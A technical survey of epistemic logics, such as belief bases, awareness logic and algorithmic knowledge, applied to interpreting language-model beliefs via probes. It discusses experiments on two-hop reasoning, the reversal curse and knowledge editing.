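Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi developed a related framework, algorithmic knowledge, in which each agent runs an algorithm on its local state to find out whether it knows something. Kaplan and Schubert compare the algorithm to ASK and note that the framework has no counterpart to TELL. The framework still uses possible worlds, and it has two operators, K for implicit knowledge and X for what the algorithm confirms. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that, because the algorithm may be of any kind, an agent can explicitly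 know φ and φ→ψ without explicitly knowing ψ, which is the pattern in Table B. The algorithm can also return "No" or "?", but the logic treats both as a lack of explicit knowledge, much like a no in a report table.

An unrestricted algorithm gives X almost no logical properties. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella therefore uses an algorithm that searches for a derivation, an approach he describes as essentially Konolige's. The agent's base is its observations, and it explicitly knows whatever its rules derive from them. For implicit knowledge, the observations serve as the local state in an interpreted system. In Pucella's main example, an eavesdropper has intercepted an encrypted message, the decryption key for that message, which is itself encrypted, and the decryption key for that key. The rules let the eavesdropper decrypt anything for which it has the decryption key, so it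 obtains the message by applying them twice. A security engineer can then use K for what one party knows about the protocol and X for what the eavesdropper can work out.

### The agent's mechanism and the observer's

In all these logics, the agent itself runs the mechanism that answers queries. The eavesdropper, for example, applies its own rules and can use the message it obtains. But the researcher runs a probe and sets its threshold, and the language model does not receive the output.

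A model and a probe together satisfy the formal definition of a belief machine. TELL adds text to the prompt, and ASK runs a sentence through the model and applies the probe. But a probe with random weights also satisfies the definition, so satisfying it does not show whose beliefs the answers describe.

Table B may therefore arise because the model does not infer q, or because it infers q in a form that the probe misses. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues are themselves language models. An oracle that detected p and p→q in another model's activations could infer q itself and report a belief that the other model never formed.

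A more direct way to study a model's own inferences is to ask it a question and require an immediate answer, without written reasoning (chain of thought). The experiments below mostly do this. They test closure only indirectly, because they use facts about people and places rather than conditionals such as p→q, and count correct answers rather than probe verdicts.

### Two-step inference

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the facts, with each fact presented separately. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs. The models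 recalled the single facts and answered the combined questions well when they could write out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The repetition constraint fails here if we count a model's own output as something it is told. The trained model already answers "Who is Russ married to?" correctly, but writing that answer down changes what it can answer about the birthplace of Russ's spouse. An analyst who simulates the model by putting its beliefs in a copy's prompt may therefore attribute to the original model conclusions it has not drawn.

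Llama 3 8B did, however, answer some combined questions correctly when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when the first fact was invented, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and the second was real, such as who created that language. In that case, it recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, but answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered close to 65 per cent of them.

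*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found the same split between near-perfect recall and chance-level combination in models of several sizes fine-tuned only on single facts. The gap can be much smaller with real facts. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models that had answered both parts of a question correctly got the whole question wrong in up to 18 per cent of cases. But the training data may already contain the combined answer when the facts are real, so a correct answer can come from storage rather than inference.

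To avoid this problem, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbols. They divided the facts into two groups. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only group 1 facts also appeared in two-step questions. The network eventually answered all new questions that combined two group 1 facts. Later in training, it improved on questions that began with a group 2 fact and ended with a group 1 fact. It stayed near chance when the second step needed a group 2 fact, however long it trained.

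They attribute this to what each half of the network learns. In a two-step question, the lower layers look up the intermediate item, such as Hay, and the upper layers must then look up the second fact. But when that fact appears on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to output it, so the upper layers never learn to look it up. Training the upper layers further on the group 2 facts, presented as internal representations, substantially improved the results, as did a design that passes the information through the same layers twice.

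### Reversing a relation

Reversing a learned fact takes only one inference step, yet models often fail to do it. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example that a model trained to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother often cannot name her son. According to the same paper, earlier work found this failure in models of every size. Balesni and colleagues report that other researchers have observed it for facts learned from natural text, large synthetic datasets and fine-tuning.

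Swapping the names in a sentence does not always give a valid inference. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts a failure only if the reversed question asks for the proper inverse of the relation. If Ann admires Ben, nothing follows about whether Ben admires Ann, so a model that drew a conclusion either way would be making a mistake.

A deduction structure could include a rule for inferring "y is a child of x" from "x is the mother of y", and another for the reverse inference. But what a language model can answer seems to depend on which name came first when it learned the fact, and the base does not record that order.

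### Consequences of edited facts

To tell structure 3 from structure 4, one would change a stored sentence and check what else changes, as editing experiments do. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on altered facts, such as a new citizenship for some person. The models stated the new facts correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time. They correctly answered about 30 per cent of questions that relied on those facts, such as who the head of state of the person's country is. On the original facts, they had answered 51 to 54 per cent of these questions correctly.

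Shi traced the failure to the form in which training stores the fact. The models process "the country she is a citizen of" in their middle layers, and after the edit the activations there still resembled the old country more often than the new one. Shi then replaced the activation at that phrase with the one the unedited model produces for the new country's name in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised one model's accuracy from 21–28 per cent, depending on the editing method, to 54–55 per cent, so the second step was largely intact. Training the model to store the fact in this form gave an accuracy of 62 to 71 per cent on the original test, higher than the models' accuracy with their own knowledge.

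The edited fact's position in the chain also affects accuracy, and the effect depends on the editing method. *SUIT* (2025) used 100 edits from the RippleEdits benchmark to test three methods that directly alter selected weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Editing method | Source | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Shi | 30 | 81–89 |
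| AlphaEdit | *SUIT* | 48 | 0 |
| SUIT | *SUIT* | 50 | 0 |
| MEMIT | *SUIT* | 26 | 0 |

The two sources used different questions, so scores can be safely compared only within a row. The test items may also partly explain three scores of exactly zero. Still, fine-tuned facts worked better at the end of a chain, and directly edited facts worked better at the beginning. On questions about other logical consequences of an edit, the three direct methods scored between 19 and 26 per cent.

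Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got much further by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about a world in which a false claim is true. After training it on documents stating that people bake cakes at 450 °F, they asked it for outputs such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. For most false claims, the models' answers tended to reflect the claim, whereas direct editing with AlphaEdit had little effect of this kind. This is weaker evidence of inference than it seems because the models could reason in writing. They may also have stored some conclusions instead of deriving them, since the documents came from detailed descriptions that already included some of the claim's implications.

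Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A base containing both the law and its negation would permit either answer, as in Table C, but would not explain why the task determines which one the model gives.

### Whether a stable rule set describes these results

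In Konolige's model, a rule applies whenever its premises are among the agent's beliefs. But whether a language model combines two facts depends on whether the facts appeared together, whether the second had already served as the second step of an inference, and how training stored them. Two language models can state the same facts and infer different things from them, whereas a deduction structure with fixed rules gives the same conclusions from the same base.

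One possible repair is to label each stored sentence with its history, such as "learned by fine-tuning" or "already used as a second step", and make the rules depend on these labels. Kaplan and Schubert's objection to Konolige's step numbers also applies here, because the labels would describe the storage system rather than the world the beliefs are about. Another repair is to add a separate rule for each combination that works. This would reproduce the known results but would not show whether a new pair of facts can be combined.

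Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models. A comparison by Balesni and colleagues on real facts suggests that the gap between immediate and written reasoning may narrow as models grow. Shi, and Zhang and colleagues, also changed training successfully, which suggests that a model could come closer to following general rules than these models do.

For now, a deduction structure is most useful for sentences that a model learned in a similar way. An analyst could take many pairs of such premises, estimate from half of them how often the model draws the conclusion, and check the estimate on the other half. Table B contains only one such pair. If the probe's "no" for q is correct, the model does not always apply modus ponens, but one pair is not enough to estimate how often it fails to.

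## Belief bases: computing possible worlds from stored sentences

A deduction model needs a set of inference rules, and the experiments on two-step inference do not reveal a set that language models follow consistently. Emiliano Lorini's logic also starts from stored sentences, but it uses them to determine which worlds the agent considers possible, instead of applying inference rules to them. The agent's further beliefs are whatever is true in all of those worlds.

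Lorini introduced the semantics in *In Praise of Belief Bases* (2018). In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018), he objects that Kripke's semantics does not explain where an agent's possible worlds come from. He wanted a logic closer to the way engineers specify robots and conversational agents, which often store information as sentences.

### States, bases and common ground

In Lorini's semantics, a state records what each agent has stored and which atoms are true. For n agents it has the form

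S = (Δ₁, …, Δₙ, V)

where Δᵢ is agent i's belief base and V is the set of true atoms. A base may contain atoms, sentences built from them with connectives, and sentences about what agents explicitly believe. It may not contain sentences about implicit belief. This avoids a circular definition, because we can check whether a stored sentence is true at a state just by looking at the bases and V, without already knowing which states are accessible.

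The other definitions are:

- Eᵢα ("agent i explicitly believes α") is true at S if and only if α is in Δᵢ.
- At S, agent i considers S′ possible if and only if every sentence in Δᵢ is true at S′.
- Iᵢφ ("agent i implicitly believes φ") is true at S if and only if φ is true at every state in the context that agent i considers possible.

The context is the set of states compatible with the agents' common ground, which is the information they commonly believe. Lorini (2019) describes the bases as private information and the common ground as public information. An agent implicitly believes whatever follows from its own base and the common ground together. The actual state may lie outside the context, since common beliefs can be false.

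Lorini's example has two agents, which in the database migration are the model (agent 1) and the engineer (agent 2). The model has stored p (the database has been backed up) and E₂p (the engineer explicitly believes p). The engineer has stored only p. Both p and q (the migration is safe to run) are true. The common ground is p→q, so the context contains every state where p→q is true.

The engineer has stored p, and the common ground ensures q, so both are true at every state in the context that she considers possible. She therefore implicitly believes p∧q, although her base contains neither q nor p∧q. The model implicitly believes p∧q for the same reason. It also implicitly believes that the engineer implicitly believes p∧q, because her base contains p at every state the model considers possible.

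This last belief depends on p→q being public. Suppose there is no common ground and each agent has stored p→q privately. Both still implicitly believe q. But the model has stored nothing about whether the engineer accepts p→q, so it considers possible a state where her base contains only p. In that state she does not implicitly believe q, so the model no longer believes that she does.

### From a report table to a base

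An analyst can apply this semantics to a report table by putting the formulas marked yes in the base, assuming no common ground, and computing the accessible states. The results for the three tables depend on whether the probe measures explicit or implicit belief.

| Table | Base | Accessible states | If the probe reports explicit belief | If the probe reports implicit belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
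| A | p | all states where p is true | fits | fits |
| B | p, p→q | all states where p and q are true | fits | fails on q |
| C | p, ¬p | none | fits only if bases may be inconsistent | fails on q |

For Table A, the accessible states include all four valuations w₁ to w₄, which is the largest set that fits the table. The agent has no belief, explicit or implicit, about q or r (the restore was tested).

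In Table B, the agent explicitly believes p and p→q, and believes q only implicitly. The experiments on two-step inference suggest testing this description by treating immediate answers as evidence of explicit belief and answers after written reasoning as evidence of implicit belief. The match is only rough, because implicit belief includes every logical consequence of the base, and some consequences would take more reasoning than any model could write.

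In Table C, no state makes both p and ¬p true, so the agent has no accessible states and implicitly believes everything. Lorini rules this out with a consistency condition, which requires each agent to have at least one accessible state in the context, both from the actual state and from every state in the context. The condition has the same effect on implicit belief as axiom D.

The context in Lorini's example does not meet this condition. It contains every state where p→q is true, including states where an agent has stored both p and ¬p, and no state is accessible to that agent from those. One can repair the example by removing these states, then repeatedly removing any state that has lost all its accessible states for some agent. This does not change the beliefs described above. Lorini's 2019 paper does not impose the condition, so an agent can explicitly believe only p and ¬p, as in Table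 C, while implicitly believing everything.

If the probe measures explicit belief, a table fits whenever its yes formulas are consistent, and every table fits if the consistency condition is dropped. This makes the logic about as permissive as a deduction model whose rules the analyst may choose freely. If the probe measures implicit belief, the test is the same as for a Kripke structure.

### Choices the reports leave open

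An analyst who puts a yes formula in the base assumes that the agent has stored it, although the agent might have derived it from other sentences. This assumption does not affect the accessible states if the base's consequences stay the same. The bases {p, p→q}, {p, q} and {p∧q} all allow exactly the states where p and q are true, so they produce the same implicit beliefs. They can lead to different implicit beliefs after the agent deletes a sentence, as the deduction structures for Table B did. The choice of base also matters to other agents, who may have beliefs about what it contains.

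A probe's yes for p→q also does not show whether the conditional belongs in the model's base or in the common ground. Moving it to the common ground leaves the same possibilities for p and q, but the model then believes the conditional only implicitly, and so does the engineer. An analyst could look for evidence of where it belongs by probing what the model thinks the engineer believes.

The common ground can also include the analyst's background assumptions. Lorini compares a sentence that defines the context to an integrity constraint, a rule that everything in a database has to satisfy. Adding r→p makes no difference to Table A, because the agent already believes p. Adding q↔r instead leaves the base {p} with only the valuations w₁ and w₂. The table still fits, but the agent now implicitly believes q↔r. If the common ground contains p→q instead, the agent implicitly believes q, and Table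 A no longer fits as a report of implicit belief.

The "no" answers cannot go into the base, because a base records only what an agent has stored. Adding ¬q for the no on q would turn a missing belief into disbelief. Table A also has a no for ¬q, so the same rule would add ¬¬q and make the base inconsistent. Adding ¬Eq ("the agent does not explicitly believe q") would not work either, because a stored sentence limits the states the agent considers possible, not the contents of its actual base. An agent could therefore consistently store both q and ¬Eq.

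The analyst must therefore use the "no" answers to check a base after building it. For explicit belief, the base must not contain any formula marked "no". For implicit belief, any such formula must not follow from the base and the common ground. Many bases can pass this check. For Table A, they include {p}, {p, q↔r} and {p, q∨r}.

De Lima and colleagues also give each agent a vocabulary, a list of the sentences its base may contain. They compare the vocabulary's role to that of awareness. It distinguishes sentences the agent could have stored but did not from sentences it could not have stored. But both get a "no" in a report table, so the analyst has to work out the vocabulary from other evidence.

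### Equivalence with Kripke-style models

Lorini calls his logic LDA, for Logic of Doxastic Attitudes ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Implicit belief in LDA is closed under implication, includes every logical truth and never includes a contradiction. Explicit belief has only one law of its own:

Eᵢα → Iᵢα

An agent implicitly believes everything it explicitly believes. But it can store p and q without storing p∧q, or store p∧q without storing q∧p. In this respect, LDA is more permissive than Levesque's logic, where explicit belief is closed under conjunction, and than local reasoning, where explicit belief does not distinguish logically equivalent sentences. This suits probes, which can classify logically equivalent sentences differently.

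Lorini proves that two kinds of Kripke-style model give the same logic as the belief-base semantics, meaning that the same formulas are satisfiable (true in at least one model) in all three. In both kinds, each world assigns every agent a set of explicit beliefs and a set of accessible worlds. In a notional model, the accessible worlds are exactly those where all the agent's explicit beliefs are true. In a quasi-notional model, they may be only some of those worlds.

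The main part of the proof turns a quasi-notional model into a set of belief bases. Take a formula that is true at some world of the model, and let n be the number of its subformulas (the formulas it is built from, including itself).

1. Merge all the worlds that agree on every subformula, which leaves at most 2ⁿ worlds, and discard any explicit beliefs that are not subformulas. The formula remains true, but an agent's explicit beliefs may be true at more worlds than it can access.
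2. For each agent and each world, introduce a new atom that is true at exactly the worlds accessible to that agent from there, and add the atom to the agent's explicit beliefs. The accessible worlds are now exactly those where all its explicit beliefs are true.
3. Turn each world into a state by reading off its explicit beliefs and true atoms. These states form the context.

The limit on the number of worlds also makes the logic decidable, because a program can check the finitely many models of that size.

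An agent could have stored a sentence that nobody probed and that rules out some of the worlds the yes formulas allow. Any of the seven sets of worlds that fit Table A can therefore come from a belief base. For the set containing w₁ and w₂, the extra sentence could be q↔r. Lorini's semantics computes the accessible worlds from a given base, but a report table does not determine the base. A modeller who stores only the yes formulas assumes that the agent believes only those formulas.

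Lorini later proved that, for formulas that mention only implicit belief, belief bases without the consistency condition give the same valid formulas as ordinary Kripke structures. Computing worlds from sentences therefore does not weaken closure. The logic fits Table B only because it has a separate operator for explicit belief.

To find the computational complexity of LDA, Lorini translated it into Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness, replacing his operators for explicit and implicit belief with their counterparts in that logic. A formula is satisfiable in LDA exactly when its translation is satisfiable in awareness logic. Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina had shown that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for several versions of awareness logic. Lorini adapted their method and concluded that it is PSPACE-complete for LDA as well. For a table of non-modal sentences, the analyst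 needs only the propositional checks described earlier.

### Model checking from bases

Given a base for each agent, checking whether a formula is true is called model checking. If a Kripke structure is written out in full, a program can do this in time polynomial in the structure's size, but the structure can be enormous. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a card game in which four players hold five cards each from a set of fifty. A Kripke structure for this game needs 5.5 × 10²³ states.

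Belief bases describe such a situation much more briefly, but checking a formula of a given size then takes more work. Lorini's 2019 paper shows that model checking from bases is PSPACE-hard, and the 2023 paper by de Lima and colleagues shows that it is PSPACE-complete, even for formulas about what an agent only believes. Their algorithm represents a state as a string of bits, with one bit for each sentence that a base may contain and one for each atom. To check whether an agent implicitly believes φ, it goes through all the strings and checks φ at each one that satisfies the agent's base. For nested beliefs, it repeats this process at each level. The algorithm can take a very long time, but it needs little memory because it keeps only one string for each level of nesting.

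De Lima and colleagues also wrote a faster program, which translates the problem into a formula with quantifiers over true and false and stores it as a compact diagram. They tested the program on a laptop, using their example of a committee voting in secret. In the basic version, the program checked what the members only believe about the votes. In the nested version, member 1 also had explicit beliefs about member 2's explicit beliefs, and the formula was more deeply nested.

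| Committee members | States (basic) | Seconds (basic) | States (nested) | Seconds (nested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2³⁰⁹ | 0.076 | 2⁴⁰⁸ | 0.081 |
| 5 | 2¹²⁴⁵ | 0.026 | 2¹⁵⁵⁰ | 0.334 |
| 7 | 2³²¹³ | 0.066 | 2³⁸⁹² | 17.6 |
| 8 | 2⁴⁷⁰⁴ | 0.101 | 2⁵⁶⁴⁸ | 90.8 |
| 10 | 2⁸⁹⁴⁰ | 0.248 | 2¹⁰⁶⁰⁰ | no result |

A simpler program that searched the states directly solved none of these cases within ten minutes. But the formulas in the test were true only for the committee of three. A false formula is easier to check because one state can be enough to refute it, so the times for the larger committees do not measure how quickly the program could confirm a belief. The nested version is closer to what an analyst would need to ask what the model thinks the engineer believes, and its running time rose steeply with the size of the committee.

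The 2023 paper also covers learning. After an agent privately adds α to its base, it implicitly believes φ exactly when it implicitly believed α→φ before. In the committee of three, if members 2 and 3 privately learn how member 1 voted, all three end up knowing every vote. *Rethinking epistemic logic with belief bases*, the 2020 journal version of Lorini's paper, also covers public announcements and forgetting.

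In all these cases, implicit beliefs change as soon as the base does, but the language models in Shi's editing experiments often failed to draw the consequences of their new facts. Implicit belief in Lorini's sense therefore describes what a model's stored sentences imply, but predicts its answers poorly.

### Introspection and desire

In the basic semantics, an agent can be wrong about its own base. An agent that has stored only p considers possible every state where p is true, including states where its own base is empty. It therefore doesn't implicitly believe that it explicitly believes p. De Lima and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that implicit belief becomes introspective if a state counts as accessible only when the agent has the same base there. The agent in Table B then implicitly believes q and implicitly believes that it doesn't explicitly believe q. The change also prevents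 an agent from consistently storing both q and ¬Eq.

The same paper derives desires from belief bases. An agent desires α if it has stored the conditional α→good, where "good" means the agent receives a reward. A state attracts the agent if at least one of the agent's desires is true there. The paper defines what the agent wants to avoid similarly, with punishment in place of reward.

### Weighted bases and contradictions

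*Graded Distributed Belief* (Lorini and Rozplokhas, 2025) gives each stored sentence a weight. A state's implausibility for an agent is the total weight of the agent's stored sentences that are false there. The agent believes φ with strength at least k if φ is true at every state in the context with an implausibility of k or less. Equivalently, φ still follows no matter which stored sentences the agent gives up, as long as their total weight is at most k.

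This gives a more informative account of Table C. If p has weight 3 and ¬p has weight 1, states where p is true have implausibility 1 and states where p is false have implausibility 3.

| k | States with implausibility of k or less | What the agent believes with strength at least k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | everything |
| 1 or 2 | those where p is true | p and what follows from it |
| 3 or more | all | logical truths only |

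With k at 1 or 2, the agent no longer believes q, which matches the table, but it also stops believing ¬p. No choice of weights and k produces all three answers as implicit beliefs, because an agent that believes both p and ¬p with strength k has no states within that limit and so believes q as well. The logic can still measure the contradiction by the smallest total weight the agent must give up to become consistent, which is 1 here. Lorini and Rozplokhas measure disagreement within a group the same way, after merging the members' bases by adding their weights. They prove that satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete.

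When stored sentences have weights, the strength of a belief can depend on whether it is stored or derived. Suppose an agent has stored p and p→q, each with weight 1. Its belief in q has strength 0, because q no longer follows if the agent gives up either sentence. If the agent has also stored q with weight 1, the strength is 1, because every state where q is false then has an implausibility of at least 2. A probe's positive result for q would be the same in both cases.

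## Awareness logics: worlds plus a filter on sentences

A belief base fits Table B because an agent can store p and p→q without storing q. Awareness logic also fits Table B, but it still models belief with possible worlds. The worlds determine what follows from the agent's beliefs, and a filter then removes every sentence the agent is not aware of. Fagin and Halpern proposed this approach in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), after Levesque had tried changing the worlds themselves.

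### Levesque's situations

In a possible world, every atomic sentence is either true or false. Levesque replaced worlds with situations, which can support an atom's truth, its falsity, both or neither. A situation is partial if it supports neither for at least one atom, and incoherent if it supports both for at least one.

Huang and Kwast's *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience* extends support to compound sentences. A situation supports the truth of ¬φ if it supports the falsity of φ, and the falsity of ¬φ if it supports the truth of φ. It supports the truth of φ∧ψ if it supports the truth of both φ and ψ, and the falsity of φ∧ψ if it supports the falsity of either. Since p→q is short for ¬(p∧¬q), a situation supports its truth if it supports the falsity of p or the truth of q.

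An agent explicitly believes φ if every situation it considers possible supports the truth of φ. All three tables fit this definition.

| Table | Situations the agent considers possible |
|---|---|
| A | one that supports the truth of p and nothing about q or r |
| B | one that supports both the truth and the falsity of p and nothing about q; another that supports the truth of p and of q |
| C | one that supports both the truth and the falsity of p and nothing about q |

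In Table C, the contradiction does not spread, because nothing in the situation bears on q (the migration is safe to run). In Table A, the agent would also answer no to r∨¬r, where r is "the restore was tested", which no Kripke structure allows.

Table B fits only if the agent leaves open that the database both has and has not been backed up, because a situation that supports the truth of p and of p→q but not of q must also support the falsity of p. The agent then explicitly believes q∨(p∧¬p), which an analyst could check by probing "either the migration is safe, or the database both has and has not been backed up".

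Fagin and Halpern thought that agents fail to believe some logical truths because they are not aware of the sentences involved, not because they consider incoherent situations possible. Huang and Kwast also find the idea of considering such situations possible counterintuitive. This objection is strong for Table B, because a model can fail to combine two beliefs without treating a contradiction as possible.

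### Why possible worlds alone cannot represent unawareness

Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, defines unawareness as the inability to entertain certain propositions, and hence to believe them. Ordinary Kripke structures have no room for this, as the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed. They started from three plausible conditions:

1. If an agent is unaware of φ, it does not know φ, and it does not know that it does not know φ.
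2. An agent never knows that it is unaware of φ.
3. If an agent is unaware of φ, it is unaware of being unaware of φ.

Suppose an agent is unaware of φ. By condition 3, it is also unaware of the sentence "I am unaware of φ". By condition 1, it does not know that it does not know this sentence. But under condition 2, no agent ever knows such a sentence, so "I do not know that I am unaware of φ" is true at every world. An agent in a Kripke structure knows whatever is true at every world, so it does know that it does not know the sentence, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore cannot be unaware of anything.

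Awareness logic escapes the argument by denying that agents know everything that is true at all worlds. One could instead give up a condition.

### The definition of general awareness

A structure for general awareness is a Kripke structure with one addition, an awareness set A(w) for each world w. The set contains the sentences that the agent is aware of there. Implicit belief (I) is still truth at every accessible world. Awareness (A) and explicit belief (E) have these definitions:

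- Aφ ("the agent is aware of φ") is true at w if and only if φ is in A(w).
- Eφ is true at w if and only if Iφ and Aφ are both true at w.

Fagin and Halpern left the meaning of awareness open. Being aware of a sentence could mean having the concepts it involves, being able to work out whether it is true, or being able to do so within a given time.

The awareness set can contain any sentences, so most closure principles fail for explicit belief. An agent can explicitly believe p and q without explicitly believing p∧q, or explicitly believe p∧q without explicitly believing q∧p. It need not explicitly believe any logical truth. Introspection also fails, because an agent that explicitly believes p may be unaware of the sentence "I believe p".

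Closure returns for any conclusion that the agent is aware of. If ψ follows from sentences the agent believes, ψ is true at every accessible world, and awareness of ψ is then enough for explicit belief:

(Eφ ∧ E(φ→ψ) ∧ Aψ) → Eψ

An analyst can bring back particular closure principles by placing conditions on the awareness set.

| Condition on the awareness set | What returns for explicit belief | Does Table B fit? |
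|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | yes |
| if it contains φ∧ψ, it contains ψ∧φ | the order of a conjunction does not matter | yes |
| it contains every part of each of its sentences | belief in φ and φ→ψ brings belief in ψ | no |
| it contains exactly the sentences built from some list of atoms | closure for all conclusions built from those atoms | no |
| it contains every sentence | full closure | no |

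### Tables A and B

Table B needs only one accessible world, where p and q are both true, and the awareness set {p, p→q}. The agent implicitly believes p, q and p→q because all three are true at that world. The filter removes q because q is not in the awareness set. The sentence ¬q is false at that world, so the agent does not believe it even implicitly, which matches the no in the table.

A single world also fits Table A if p is true there, q and r are false, and the awareness set is {p}. The agent then implicitly believes that the migration is unsafe and that nobody has tested the restore, but it is not aware of either sentence. A Kripke structure needs at least two worlds to account for the four noes because it can represent them only as uncertainty. Awareness logic can represent them all as unawareness, or represent q as uncertain and r as outside the agent's awareness.

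The readings predict different results when someone mentions the restore test without saying whether it took place. An uncertain model still believes neither r nor ¬r. A model with the single world just described becomes aware of r and ¬r, and immediately explicitly believes ¬r.

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of someone reading a cookbook who knows the colour of her phone but isn't thinking about it until somebody asks. Unawareness in this sense is a poor explanation for a probe's "no", because a researcher probes q by having the model read a sentence that expresses q, just as somebody asks the woman about her phone. If unawareness does explain the "no", it has to be either a lasting inability, such as the lack of a concept, or a failure to work out the answer in the computation available.

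A reporter can avoid this difficulty. An activation oracle can answer a question about activations the model produced while reading something else, so the model never sees the question. If the oracle reports no belief about the restore while the model reads an unrelated invoice, the restore may simply not have come up.

### Table C and frames of mind

Table C does not fit if the agent must have at least one accessible world, as KD45 requires, because explicit beliefs are true at every accessible world, and p and ¬p are never both true at the same world. Halpern and Pucella prove that any consistent set of non-modal sentences can be exactly the non-modal sentences that a KD45 agent with an awareness set explicitly believes.

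K45 removes even this constraint, because an agent with no accessible worlds implicitly believes everything. The awareness set {p, ¬p} then limits the agent's explicit beliefs to the two sentences marked yes in Table C. The worlds contribute nothing here, because the awareness set is a copy of the belief set. The same construction fits any finite table.

To model contradictory beliefs, Fagin and Halpern proposed local reasoning, the logic of separate belief states that already accommodated Tables B and C. They describe the agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. Each belief state is a non-empty set of worlds, and the agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world of at least one belief state. In Table C, p is true throughout one belief state and ¬p throughout another, but p∧¬p is not true throughout any, so the agent does not believe it. Levesque's agent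 does believe p∧¬p, because its explicit beliefs are closed under conjunction. A query about p∧¬p would therefore distinguish the two accounts.

As the earlier discussion of Stalnaker showed, separate frames explain too much if an analyst can add one whenever two beliefs fail to combine. Limiting the number of frames makes the logic testable. If an agent has at most two frames, then at least two of any three beliefs it has must hold throughout the same frame, and the agent also believes the conjunction of those two. Two frames would not be enough if a probe returned yes for three sentences and no for the conjunction of each pair. *Complexity results for logics of local reasoning and inconsistent belief* (2005) describes an infinite hierarchy of logics of this general kind. The ordinary modal logic K is at the top, with full closure under conjunction, and closure gets progressively weaker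 further down.

Frames of mind suit cases in which an agent meets the same thing under two names. In a puzzle of Kripke's, Peter hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician without realising that they are one man, and believes that only the pianist has musical talent. A language model could read in one document that "the orders database" has a backup and in another that "DB-7" has none, when these are the same database. But suppose the model also accepts the sentence "the orders database is not DB-7". If the analyst translates both names by the same term, the sentence becomes the claim that a database is not itself. That claim contradicts itself, so no frame can hold it, and the analyst has to give the two names separate terms.

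### Awareness generated by atoms

With no conditions on the awareness set, it is hard to say what awareness is. Suppose a model is aware of "if the database has been backed up, the migration is safe to run" but not of "the migration is safe to run". The model can't be missing a concept needed for the second sentence, because it has just read that sentence as part of the first.

One natural condition makes awareness depend only on subject matter. The agent has a list of atoms, and it is aware of a sentence exactly when all the sentence's atoms are on the list. Kubono and Tojo distinguish this awareness *of* something from awareness *that* something is the case. The second kind can apply to complex sentences separately and may depend on how quickly the agent can compute their truth.

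Table B rules out atom-generated awareness under Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit belief. The yes for p→q means that the agent is aware of p→q, so both p and q are on its list. Since p and p→q are true at every accessible world, q is too. The agent is therefore aware of q and implicitly believes it, which makes q an explicit belief, but Table B has a no for q.

Huang and Kwast try to tie awareness closely to subject matter without restoring closure. Under their "regular awareness", an agent is aware of a sentence if and only if it is aware of the sentence's negation, and aware of a conjunction if and only if it is aware of both parts. For sentences that do not mention belief or awareness, the agent's awareness therefore depends only on which atomic sentences it is aware of. Their stricter definition of explicit belief requires the agent to implicitly believe φ and to be aware of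 *believing* φ, which in their logic is the same as being aware of its own awareness of φ.

In their example, a child in the rain notices that the ground is wet and knows that she has noticed. She also senses that the air has become more humid but is not aware of sensing it, and she cannot perceive that the relative humidity is about 70 per cent. On the stricter definition, only the belief about the ground is explicit. Table B fits this logic if the model is aware of q but not aware of being aware of it. But the model must also be aware of being aware of p→q, and it is hard to see why it would have this higher-order awareness for the whole conditional but not for q, its second half.

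### One query to separate uncertainty from unawareness

Atom-generated awareness fits Table A and makes the table's two readings easy to tell apart. The sentence q∨¬q is true at every world, so the agent always implicitly believes it, but it explicitly believes it exactly when q is on its list. If the probe returns yes for q∨¬q, the noes for q and ¬q reflect uncertainty, and the migration is safe at some accessible worlds but not at others. If the probe returns no, the agent is unaware of q. Probing r∨¬r similarly shows whether the agent is aware of the restore test.

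*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) uses sentences of this form in a logic of ignorance. It defines an agent as ignorant whether φ if the agent leaves open both φ and ¬φ, or does not grasp the topic of φ. Each atom has a topic, a longer sentence's topic combines those of its atoms, and the agent has one overall topic covering everything it grasps. No agent can leave open that a logical truth is false, so an agent can be ignorant whether q∨¬q only by not grasping the topic of q.

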